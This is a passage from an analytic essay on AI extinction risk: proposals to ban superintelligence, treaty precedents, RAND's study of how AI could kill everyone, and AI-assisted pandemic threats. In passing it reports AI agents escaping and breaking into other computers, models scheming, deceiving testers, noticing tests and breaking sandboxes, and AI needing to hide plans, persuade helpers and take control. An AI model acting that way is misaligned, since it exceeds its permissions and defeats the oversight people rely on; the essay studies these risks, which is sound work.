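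The incidents changed what powerful people said. Cappelen and colleagues quote an older interview in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said, "Right now, we don't have an emergency." In September 2026 he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination and global cooperation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the pace needed control. This is still far from a ban, since both want to manage progress towards more powerful AI and neither company promised to stop pursuing it.

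In August, Axios reported that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks. In September, the Associated Press reported a wider pause, which OpenAI said would last until it had better safeguards. These pauses show that a leading company can make a real sacrifice, but the company can also end its pause, and its rivals don't have to join. The accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed at the White House in September covers internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary, nobody can enforce it in court, and it does not limit what the companies may build.

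According to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Casar would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new federal agency had set safety rules. People who broke the ban could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies could be dissolved. The article also reports that ten House members from both parties cited escaped AI agents when they urged House leaders to speed up oversight bills. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that several employees of AI companies support the Sanders bill but that it is unlikely to pass Congress. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reports that a British bill has a similar aim. Even if both bills passed, they would bind only two countries, although the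 American bill would direct the government to seek international agreements.

The talks between the United States and China are further from a ban than these bills. In September the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue. In November their presidents agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement includes the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump has also said that he opposes any "globalist regulation" of AI. Trager (2026), in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek translation of a *Foreign Affairs* article on slowing the AI race, sees little hope of a binding treaty for now. He recommends an international body that would set standards, as similar bodies do for global finance.

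Pressure for a ban was still growing at the end of the year. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* describes new demands in Congress in late November, after Meta's AI chief warned that people could lose control of superintelligence. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urges governments not to wait for another warning shot. The year's events suggest that small accidents can reduce doubt about the danger, the first obstacle to a ban, within months. The race between the two leading countries has barely slowed, though a larger accident might slow it more.

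### Treaties that held and treaties that leaked

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, is probably the best precedent for a verified ban. It removed most of the world's chemical weapons but didn't stop determined governments from keeping or making small amounts. According to Scher and colleagues, countries declared 97 production facilities and have verifiably destroyed most of them. In 2023 inspectors confirmed the destruction of the last declared stockpile. But Syria used sarin in 2017, four years after it joined, and Britain blamed Russia for a nerve-agent attack in Salisbury in 2018. The convention also allows surprise inspections, which Scher and colleagues use as a model for their own, but no member requested one in its first 25 years.

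The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975 without any inspectors, did much worse. The Soviet Union helped launch it and then expanded a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only when a senior scientist defected in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

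A large AI training run is more like a chemical factory than a germ laboratory, because it needs rare equipment and a lot of electricity. Research into better algorithms is more like the Soviet biological weapons programme, which scientists could hide inside institutes that also did legitimate work. An AI ban would need to control both. It could resemble the chemical weapons treaty in its first years and the biological weapons treaty later, if secret research reduced the number of chips needed to violate the ban.

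Cappelen and colleagues hope that a taboo could form against advanced AI like the one against human cloning. Nobody is known to have cloned a human being, although scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and monkeys by 2018. Many countries forbid human cloning, but the only worldwide agreement is a nonbinding United Nations declaration from 2005. A taboo against cloning is much easier to sustain, however, because few people want a clone and no army or company would fall behind without one. The taboo against altering the genes of future children was weaker. In 2018 a Chinese scientist, He Jiankui, announced the birth of gene-edited twins, and he later went to prison.

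A treaty against AGI would have to work better than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which still counts as a success even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues argue that a ban on superintelligence must not fail even once. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that a ban prompted by accidents could last, because none of the accidents in their examples has influenced a technology for a thousand years. If a ban has a 1% chance of collapsing each year, it lasts a century on average and has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting a thousand years. Even if the yearly risk were only 0.1%, its chance of lasting that long would be 37%.

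In MIRI's proposal, Scher and colleagues call for a halt of perhaps decades, not a thousand years, until researchers have shown over several years that they can control advanced AI. A permanent ban would probably need a lasting change in values or a world government strong enough to suppress every attempt to build advanced AI.

### How extinction could still follow

A ban that works gives AI short of AGI more time to cause a disaster. In the worked example, with a hazard of 0.001% a year and no permanent stop, the chance of extinction before AGI is about 0.02%. Suppose a ban lasts fifty years and halves the hazard during that time. The ban years add 0.025% to the original 0.02%, which still applies once development resumes, so the total more than doubles to 0.045%. If defenders used the fifty years to halve the later hazard too, the total would still be 0.035%. These numbers are small, and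 people who want a ban accept the longer exposure because they think AGI and its successors are much more dangerous. Scher and colleagues call even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable.

How much a ban reduces the hazard depends on what stays legal. MIRI's draft permits and encourages specialised research in fields such as drug discovery, and it allows exemptions for medical technology even above the main training limit. This research would include systems like the one Urbina and others used to generate candidate chemical weapons. The draft's authority could refuse an exemption for a dangerous tool, but its mandate is to prevent superintelligence, which a narrow biological model does not bring closer.

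Published general models would also remain available, as after any other halt. Scher and colleagues accept this and rely on the limit of 10^23 operations to prevent large modifications, but small ones take far fewer operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each word fragment in the data, so adapting a model with 70 billion parameters to a billion fragments of specialised text would take about 4 × 10^20 operations. This is less than a twentieth of the amount at which monitoring begins. Sixteen H100s could do it in under a day, and it would be legal to own them without registering them.

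Scher and colleagues reply that a halt would still reduce misuse compared with continued progress, because it would prevent more capable models. They also think humanity could probably survive the worst that people might do with AI as a tool. Their first point seems right for any given year, but it is weaker over a long ban, because the tools around the models would still improve. Aguirre's plan is more exposed to this problem because it lets strong specialised tools keep improving.

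A secret programme could also defeat a ban. If it built AGI, any extinction that followed would not count as extinction without AGI. The remaining concern is that a government secretly develops AI for weapons that falls short of AGI. Secrecy would keep outsiders from noticing poor safety, as it did at Sverdlovsk until the anthrax escaped. A country that suspected its rival of cheating might also start its own programme. The draft's defenders can answer that states are already free to run such programmes without inspections, so a ban that some states evade may still be safer than none.

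Enforcing a ban could itself start a war. The draft treaty begins with diplomacy and sanctions but then lets countries disrupt a project by other means. Scher and colleagues consider the creation of even one superintelligence outside the treaty about as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange, and a government that agreed could justify almost any attack to prevent it. States have used force against suspected weapons programmes before. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007, and in 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons it turned out not to have. None of the targets had nuclear weapons, but an AI ban would have to bind countries that do, so a wrong guess about what was happening inside a data centre could do far more harm.

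Countries might also hold each other back without any treaty. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which each state deters its rivals from racing ahead by threatening to sabotage their AI projects. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, point out that this works only while states can monitor and sabotage each other's projects. Security would have to keep out terrorists but not rival governments. They rate the risk of war as high under such threats, medium if governments continue to intervene little, and low under an agreed halt.

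Those ratings are judgements by researchers who favour a halt, and the low rating fits a halt that the great powers accept better than one that a great power is breaking. Proponents can fairly reply that the race could cause a war anyway. Aguirre expects that a country about to lose the race would see its rival's success as a threat to its existence. The losing country might begin by sabotaging training runs or attacking chip factories, and the attacks would end only when the countries could no longer race or could no longer strike. A ban that prevented such a war would lower the hazard even if enforcing it carried some risk.

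A very small increase in the risk of war would cancel the benefit of a ban. If enforcement added a 0.1% yearly chance of a war between great powers, and 1% of such wars ended in extinction, the risk of extinction would rise by 0.001% a year. That is as much as the entire hazard in the worked example and twice what the fifty-year ban was supposed to remove. The 1% is only a placeholder, and many researchers doubt that even a nuclear war would kill everyone.

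## RAND's attempt to describe how AI could kill everyone

The hazard rate in the worked example is a placeholder. Replacing it with an estimate requires explaining how AI would kill everyone, which people who warn about AI often find hard. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over the danger, wrote in September 2026 that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios", according to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026).

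Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon, three sceptics at the RAND Corporation, tried to describe how AI could kill everyone. They published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. RAND is an American research institute best known for its Cold War studies of nuclear strategy. It had already assessed AI for the US government alongside asteroids, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, severe pandemics and rapid climate change (RAND, 2024). The 2025 study covered only extinction.

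### The hypothesis

Vermeer summarises the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team's hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. One convincing scenario would refute it. For three dangers commonly regarded as existential (nuclear war, pathogens and climate change), the team worked out what killing everyone would require. They asked whether AI could succeed, not whether it would try, and they did not count the collapse of society as success.

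The word "conclusively" makes the hypothesis easy to defend, because a scenario with a 5% chance of killing everyone would be a terrible risk but not a conclusive threat. RAND's three researchers also examined only three methods and may have missed others. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025), a reply from a nonprofit that works on these dangers, objects that advanced AI would have no reason to limit itself to these methods, and that nobody can predict the plans of something much smarter than themselves. This objection applies better to superintelligence than to AI short of AGI, because people would have to think of most of the weaker system's methods themselves.

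The team gave no probabilities. Forecasters often put the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 between 0 and 10%, but Vermeer doubts that such figures help anyone make policy. He also opposes shutting down AI development, arguing that people should not give up its benefits to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. That argument seems to need a probability, because benefits that justify a one-in-a-million chance of extinction might not justify a one-in-twenty chance. His other recommendations don't depend on a probability, since fewer nuclear weapons, limits on potent greenhouse gases, better pandemic surveillance and more AI safety research would all be useful even if AI never threatened anyone's survival.

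### Nuclear weapons

Nine countries own more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. The RAND team concluded that some people would most likely survive even if AI launched all of them. The explosions could not hit everyone directly, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the usable farmland. Fires in the areas with the most fuel would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. The ash comparison is the weakest of these points, because a smaller disaster might still starve everyone. Estimating that risk requires models of nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities would cause.

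The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes RAND's study at length, lists three ways in which AI could lead to nuclear use. A government could give AI a role in its launch decisions. False messages or falsified technical data could convince leaders that they had to strike. AI could gain control of the weapons without permission. According to the Los Angeles Times, the RAND team thought that existing safeguards prevent AI from causing nuclear use, but that this could change. The Observatory points out that the team took deception and unauthorised control seriously, and ruled out extinction only because a single nuclear winter probably would not cause it.

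AI short of AGI could therefore plausibly help to start a nuclear war. RAND doubts that such a war would kill everyone because today's arsenals are too small. Better AI would not weaken that argument, but more warheads might. The world had about 70,000 in the mid-1980s, and the number may not stay low through centuries without AGI.

A commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* was less reassuring than RAND in October 2026. UA.NEWS's *AI and nuclear war could lead to the extinction of humanity* reports that the commission thinks nuclear war followed by famine could cause extinction by 2100, and that malicious use of AI could too, particularly through biological weapons. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) adds that both remain unlikely. The commission compared 17 threats by how many years of healthy life they could take away. That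 comparison didn't require working out whether the last scattered survivors would die, so RAND's analysis is probably better evidence on that point.

### Pathogens

Vermeer's team considered a pandemic a plausible extinction threat. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people, and one that killed 99.9999% would leave about 8,000. Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. Some forecasting tournaments define extinction as a population below 5,000, which would require a disease to kill all but one person in about 1.7 million.

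The team thought a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it infected, and that AI could help spread it worldwide. The main obstacle to extinction is that some communities would isolate themselves. In 1918 American Samoa quarantined arriving ships and recorded no deaths from the influenza pandemic, while neighbouring Western Samoa lost about a fifth of its people. To cause extinction, someone would have to find every isolated community and kill its people another way. In the passage that The Sociable quotes, the team said it could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk, but "cannot rule out the possibility".

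An attacker might also combine several methods, so that one killed people whom another had missed. The team warned that a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe. This warning is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that extinction is implausible unless someone seeks it, because a war that nobody meant to end humanity could leave a population that small.

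A small population alone may not be very dangerous, though. The low estimate of natural extinction risk that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites is based on the survival of the genus *Homo*, which probably numbered well under a million for most of its history. Survivors of a modern collapse would have better knowledge than those ancestors but fewer of their practical skills, and they might face a damaged climate.

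### Potent greenhouse gases

Even if AI accelerated ordinary climate change, people would still have somewhere to live, if only near the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer writes that a few hundred million tonnes of them would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. For comparison, people make more plastic than that every year.

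This scenario came closest to refuting the hypothesis. The Sociable quotes the team calling it "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", though the team found it unclear how AI would be instrumental. The Observatory omits this assessment when it reports that the team thought all three methods were highly unlikely to kill everyone.

The task is harder than the comparison with plastic suggests. The world makes roughly a million tonnes a year of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), potent greenhouse gases used in many refrigerators and air conditioners. At that rate, making 300 megatons would take about 300 years. Governments have also agreed to cut HFCs under the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. IGSD (2024), a background note from an environmental institute, estimates that reducing HFCs could avoid up to 0.5 °C of warming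 by 2100.

It would also be hard to hide production on this scale. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a gas the Montreal Protocol bans, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. A 0.01% leak from a secret stockpile of 300 megatons of a similar gas would release 30,000 tonnes. The CFC-11 increase went unreported for about five years, but a programme of this size would take much longer. Even after a release, the oceans would absorb much of the heat at first and delay the full warming. People might use that time to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight.

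A state with a huge chemical industry that wanted to end humanity could try this without AI, and the extinction would then not count as caused by AI under the counterfactual test. AI would add to the risk if it let a few people run production that now needs the cooperation of thousands, any of whom might object. Highly automated factories could make that possible, perhaps without AGI.

### Who could meet the four requirements

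Vermeer's team concluded that AI would need four things to kill everyone:

- an objective to cause extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep going without people to maintain it

The attempt would fail if the AI lacked any of them. This assumes the AI is acting on its own. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that experts worry both about people losing control of AI and about people using it as a weapon. In the second case, people can supply whatever the AI lacks.

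It is easy to give an AI the goal of killing everyone. In 2023 someone set up an autonomous agent based on GPT-4, called it ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity. It searched the internet for weapons, posted on Twitter and achieved nothing. A system can have a harmful goal without general intelligence, but it has to pursue that goal for long enough to achieve it. METR's measurements of task length are reliable only up to 16 hours, whereas the greenhouse-gas scenario would take at least years. People can sustain a project for that long, but they very rarely want to kill everyone, including themselves. Terrorists and governments usually expect their own side to survive.

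Someone who doesn't want extinction could still build something that causes it. In 1960 Herman Kahn, a RAND strategist, described a hypothetical "doomsday machine" that would automatically kill everyone if an enemy attacked. Its owner would build it as a deterrent and hope that it never went off. Kahn considered such a machine unacceptable, and there is no evidence that anyone has built one, but it would need only narrow automation. Vermeer writes that none of his team's scenarios could happen by accident. That may be true, but a false alarm could set off a doomsday machine.

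AI short of AGI can already get into computers without authorization, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, but controlling physical systems is harder. For the pathogen scenario, the team thought AI would need human helpers or generally capable robots. A commenter on the Observatory's article suspected that drones are already good enough, while the Observatory thinks AI could hire people. A government that uses AI already has laboratories, factories and staff, so this requirement hardly restricts it. A small group has far fewer of these resources. In *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024), a discussion among RAND experts, Jeff Alstott worries that people in such groups could gain technical knowledge that was once rare. His example is the return of smallpox.

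An AI that can persuade people needs less direct control of machines, so the second and third requirements can partly replace each other. Multiplying separate probabilities for the four requirements would therefore repeat the mistake Christiano identified in the ten-step estimate for AGI.

As for concealment, Vermeer notes that developers have already observed AI with a capacity for scheming and deception. But deceiving a tester is much easier than hiding a plan from every government for years. The Soviet biological weapons programme came closer to that level of secrecy, but its scientists could believe they were defending their country. Helpers who knew that the aim was extinction would be more likely to talk. AI could help most with concealment by reducing the number of helpers.

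Continuing to operate without people is the hardest requirement for AI short of AGI to meet. Computers need electricity, repairs and eventually new chips, and the team expected the infrastructure that provides these to shut down once a pandemic had killed enough people. A system that could run all of it alone would do so much of the work people now do that it would probably count as AGI. Human perpetrators could keep machines running from a shelter for a while, but they would also have to die for humanity to go extinct.

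This requirement matters less when the cause of death would persist without further action, as greenhouse gases would stay in the air after everyone who released them had died. According to The Sociable, the study lists only large-scale manufacturing, concealment and the objective for the greenhouse-gas scenario. It is therefore doubtful that every scenario needs all four requirements.

Business Today's *Could AI really kill us all?* describes a discussion at *MIT Technology Review* in which one contributor saw no realistic way for AI with present-day abilities to kill everyone, while another was more cautious. The first view seems right for AI acting alone. When people use AI as a tool, the risk depends on how often a capable group tries to kill everyone and how likely each attempt is to succeed. One serious attempt a century with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success would give a risk of 0.001%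 a year, the rate in the worked example, though only the part of that risk added by AI would count as caused by AI. RAND's analysis suggests that the chance of success is low, but it doesn't quantify that chance or address how often anyone would try.

### Taking control first

The Observatory's main objection is that AI would not have to kill everyone directly, because it could take control first. Conquerors seldom kill all their new subjects. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01% of the country's 9 million people. An AI that took power in a similar way, perhaps with the help of propaganda and hired workers, could cause extinction later by any means and over any length of time.

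A commenter replied that this changes the subject, because RAND had deliberately limited its study to methods of extinction, and losing control would not make nuclear weapons any better at killing everyone. The commenter added that even a rogue AI would have a limited set of tools, and wanted the Observatory to describe a strategy that would work. The reply was that control makes simple methods sufficient. The perpetrators of past genocides often used basic technology against people who could not resist. A ruler can also order some subjects to kill others, and an AI that could never lose power could take as long as it needed.

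That answer is convincing if control lasts. A ruler with unlimited time would eventually find isolated communities, and nobody could stop it from making greenhouse gases. But Rotterdam is poor evidence that control would last. The Dutch army had already been fighting for four days when Germany bombed the city, and Germany threatened to bomb others too. It then governed through an occupation force and Dutch officials, and lost the country within five years.

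The objection adds little to the case for extinction without AGI. To rule humanity permanently, an AI would have to prevent rebellions, run an economy and eventually replace the people who maintained it. A system that could do all this would almost certainly be AGI, so any extinction it caused would not count here. The Observatory also gives AGI as its example of something that might take power. Several specialised systems might be able to rule together, but the group would also come close to meeting the definition of AGI.

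People could also use weaker AI to take power themselves. A government with AI surveillance and automated weapons might be much harder to overthrow than earlier dictatorships. Permanent rule by such a government could be an existential catastrophe in the broad sense, but the rulers would want to stay alive and would have little reason to kill everyone else. The extinction risk would come mainly from reckless decisions that nobody else could block. Cappelen and colleagues describe protecting power as one motive for banning AGI. If the rulers also banned AGI for that reason, the risk could last for centuries.

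## Engineered pandemics made easier by AI

Many people who worry about AI short of AGI worry most about biological threats. RAND's team could not rule out a pandemic that kills everyone, and a pandemic requires less of AI than the other extinction methods RAND considered. People can supply the motive and the laboratory and do the physical work, so AI need only supply knowledge or a design. Because a pathogen copies itself once released, a small group could do harm on a scale that otherwise takes a nuclear arsenal or a huge chemical industry.

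The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) describes a meeting of about 80 people from government, industry and research, who saw biology as a central concern for national security. Several speakers feared that AI would let non-experts do work that has so far required long technical training.

The usual example of a group with the motive is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that carried out nerve-agent attacks in the 1990s. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that it also tried to make an anthrax weapon, and that it hoped to kill all of humanity except its own several thousand members. The cult had money and trained scientists, but its biological attacks apparently harmed nobody, though better advice might have changed that. Even if the cult had fully succeeded, its members would have survived, so humanity would not have gone extinct.

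### Chatbots and biological design models

Two kinds of AI can help an attacker. Chatbots can explain known techniques and suggest why an experiment failed, which mainly helps people who lack training. Biological design models, which are trained on protein or DNA sequences instead of ordinary text, propose new sequences. They mainly help experts, who have the skill to judge and test the proposals.

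Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used the design models Evo 1 and Evo 2 to write complete genomes for viruses, and that 16 of the designs worked. The viruses infect bacteria, not people. The researchers tested nearly 300 designs, according to the Russian science newspaper *Troitsky Variant*, so about 5% worked. The natural virus they started from was an easy case because it has only 5,386 letters of DNA and makes 11 proteins, and biologists have studied it for decades.

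Researchers can easily test hundreds of virus designs on bacteria in a dish. They cannot check in the same way whether a new virus would spread among people and kill them, and animals are an imperfect guide. Design models for human disease therefore face the same shortage of feedback that slows AI in other kinds of work. However, *Silicon meets DNA* points out that a relatively small model adapted to good biological data can design new viruses of this kind, so a ban that limits computing power might restrain design models less than general ones.

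The two kinds of help may merge as chatbots learn to operate specialised software. A novice could then ask for a design in plain language, but would still have to judge whether it was sound and physically produce it.

### The trial with 153 novices

The best evidence about novices comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. The tasks modelled producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. One group could use the internet, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Nobody coached either group or gave them instructions for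 the experiments.

Four of the 77 people with chatbots (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). That difference is far too small to show an effect. The chatbot group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding compared with 55.3% of the other group, but even that gap could plausibly be due to chance.

So few people finished that, if chatbots had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters and specialists in biosecurity and virology for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecasters predicted that 27% of novices would finish with chatbots and 12% without, overestimating both how many would finish and how much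 chatbots would help.

Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that they had not planned in advance. It estimated that a chatbot makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Chatbots may therefore have slightly lowered the chance of success, or they may have more than doubled it. The chatbot group also got further before giving up. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people completed the step with a chatbot than without one.

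Chatbots help novices much more with biology tasks done on a computer than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with language models answered 4.16 times as accurately as novices with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. A co-author of the laboratory trial recalls in a post published by METR (2026) that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, which was part of the reason for running the trial.

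One explanation for the gap is tacit knowledge, the practical skill gained by doing laboratory work. Participants in both groups of the trial rated YouTube, where they could watch someone work, as more useful than any single chatbot. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* quotes the microbiologist Michael Imperiale, who says making a virus is not as simple as putting genetic material into cells and hoping. People have to work out why a delicate experiment failed, a skill they can't learn from a textbook alone.

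Another, less reassuring explanation is that the chatbots gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviews the participants' notebooks and conversations. For one task, only 29 of the 77 people with chatbots reached the hands-on stage with a plan that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 (41%) succeeded. They may have been the most able participants, so the others might not have matched that rate even with better advice. But many of the mistakes came from the chatbots, and the paper reports that 2026 models no longer make them.

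In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further, arguing that inexperience is a weak defence because the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. Like Rodriguez and some of his colleagues, they work for SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to prevent biological attacks, which gives them expertise but also a reason to emphasise the danger.

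Nobody appears to have repeated the trial with 2026 models, so the upper limit of 2.62 applies only to models more than a year old. The trial also left out experts, who can spot wrong answers and ask better questions. But it may have overstated what novices can do, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case.

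### What developers report about their own models

OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help novices with basic relevant training create biological or chemical threats. When BGR reported this definition in June 2025, OpenAI still placed o3 below the threshold. During 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all tightened their safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. OpenAI has since given the rating to cheaper and faster products. According to the website Tokenfeed, GPT-5.5 Instant was the first model in OpenAI's "Instant" line to receive it.

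Anthropic has a separate threshold, CB-2, for help with *novel* chemical and biological weapons. In November 2026 it decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached it. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the system card, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model. Expert teams used the model on a difficult project involving viruses that infect bacteria, and 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". The model seems to save experts a lot of time but not yet to give them a workable plan.

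These assessments come from the developers, who want to sell the models and who choose the thresholds, run most of the tests and interpret the results. thezvi agrees with the decision on CB-2 but complains that Anthropic has not explained what result would have crossed that threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists a change to the threshold for novel weapons since the previous report. Constantin (2026) says in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the company downgraded its own February verdict after disclosing that lapse.

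Outside groups, including the UK AI Security Institute, also tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release. But Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that suspicion of being tested appears in the model's output more often than it did in that of its recent predecessors. Anthropic admits that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

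Filters stop some misuse. Fable 5.2, the widely available version of the same model, blocks most biology research tasks, but organisations can apply for fuller access. These restrictions should hinder a novice at home more than a trained scientist at an approved institution. They don't prevent misuse of models with published weights, because users can remove the safeguards.

Some trained scientists do seem to be trying to use AI to develop biological weapons. CBS News reports in *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) that in September 2026 Anthropic blocked scientists whose work with its models could support the development of such weapons. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, reports that some of these users were state-backed research groups. "Could support" is Anthropic's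 judgement, and much legitimate research would fit that description. Still, these users had the skills that the trial's participants lacked.

### From an attempt to extinction

Almost all of this evidence concerns how many people could attempt a biological attack. Extinction risk also depends on how often an attempt causes a pandemic that kills a large share of humanity, and how often such a pandemic kills everyone.

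Suppose that, without AI, one group attempts an attack every ten years, 1% of attempts cause a pandemic on that scale, and 1 in 1,000 of those pandemics kills everyone. The risk of extinction is then 0.0001% a year, a tenth of the hazard in the worked example. If AI made attempts 1.4 times as common, it would add 0.00004% a year. If it made them ten times as common, it would add 0.0009% a year, nearly as much as the worked example's entire hazard.

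All of these inputs are invented, and the tenfold case is misleading if the new attackers are novices. A novice with a chatbot would most likely try to copy a known pathogen, and no known pathogen could kill everyone. Thousands of such attackers could make the world much more dangerous while adding almost nothing to the risk of extinction. A single expert team with a powerful design model might increase that risk more than all of them.

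A pandemic that kills a large share of humanity is plausible. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites estimates that the 1918 influenza killed 1–5% of the world's population and that European diseases killed about 90% of the indigenous people of the Americas. He also describes two scenarios for an engineered pandemic. In one, the disease spreads so fast that food, water, power and policing break down. In the other, it infects most of humanity before anyone falls ill. Both end with the collapse of civilisation, but not necessarily with extinction. Even a disease that killed 90% of all people would leave more than 800 million alive, roughly the world's population in 1750.

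Killing everyone is much harder, partly because some communities are isolated, which RAND's team saw as the main obstacle. Tuvalu, a Pacific island country, had no outbreak of COVID-19 until late 2022, almost two years after vaccination began elsewhere. A deadlier disease would give governments a stronger reason to close their borders. A disease that took a long time to cause symptoms might arrive before borders closed, but it would have to reach every remote community by then.

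People also differ in their immune systems, so some might survive a virus that kills most of those it infects. In 1950 Australia released a virus to control its rabbits, and at first it killed more than 99% of those it infected. Milder strains soon took over, and the surviving rabbits passed on their resistance. A second rabbit disease spread across the country in the 1990s, yet Australia still has about 200 million rabbits by common estimates. People also have defenses that rabbits lack, such as border closures and vaccines.

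Vaccines, drugs and protective equipment only have to save enough people somewhere for humanity to survive, and isolated communities would give researchers more time. AI could also speed up their work. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, partly to find new medicines and vaccines. A fast pandemic could still kill the researchers or shut the factories before a vaccine was ready, and survivors on an island may be unable to make one.

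### The case against high estimates

Sceptics argue that, to cause extinction, a single pathogen would have to spread easily, stay unnoticed for a long time, kill almost everyone it infected, and do so in every climate and against every pattern of immunity. Some of these properties conflict. A disease that overwhelms the body tends to cause noticeable symptoms quickly, which gives people a chance to isolate the sick. Natural pathogens have many such trade-offs, and biologists don't understand them well enough to remove them at will.

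The designers also could not know whether they had succeeded without testing the pathogen on many people, which would probably reveal what they were doing. Few groups would want to build such a pathogen. One that might kill everyone is useless for conquest, and it makes a poor deterrent because a government could hardly prove that it had one without helping its enemies prepare a defence. The Soviet biological weapons programme is a partial counterexample, because it prepared contagious diseases as weapons despite the danger to Soviet citizens, but its leaders did not want to end humanity.

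ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a 2017 paper that calls extinction mainly through an engineered pathogen extremely unlikely but does not rule it out. Ord estimates the risk over the coming century to be as high as 1 in 30, though his figure covers existential catastrophe as well as extinction. The sceptics' arguments are strong evidence against a risk that high from a single release of one pathogen. They are weaker against an attacker who doesn't need every property in the same pathogen. As Christiano argued about the steps towards AGI, a list of obstacles makes success look too unlikely if some of them can be avoided.

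### Several agents at once, and mirror bacteria

An attacker might release several pathogens together, but people isolated from one, such as those on a closed island, would avoid the others too. If 1 in 10,000 people were isolated in this way, more than 800,000 would survive however many pathogens the attacker released. Under the unrealistic assumption that surviving one pathogen made nobody more likely to survive another, three that each left 1% of people alive would leave about 8,000 people, and six would probably leave none.

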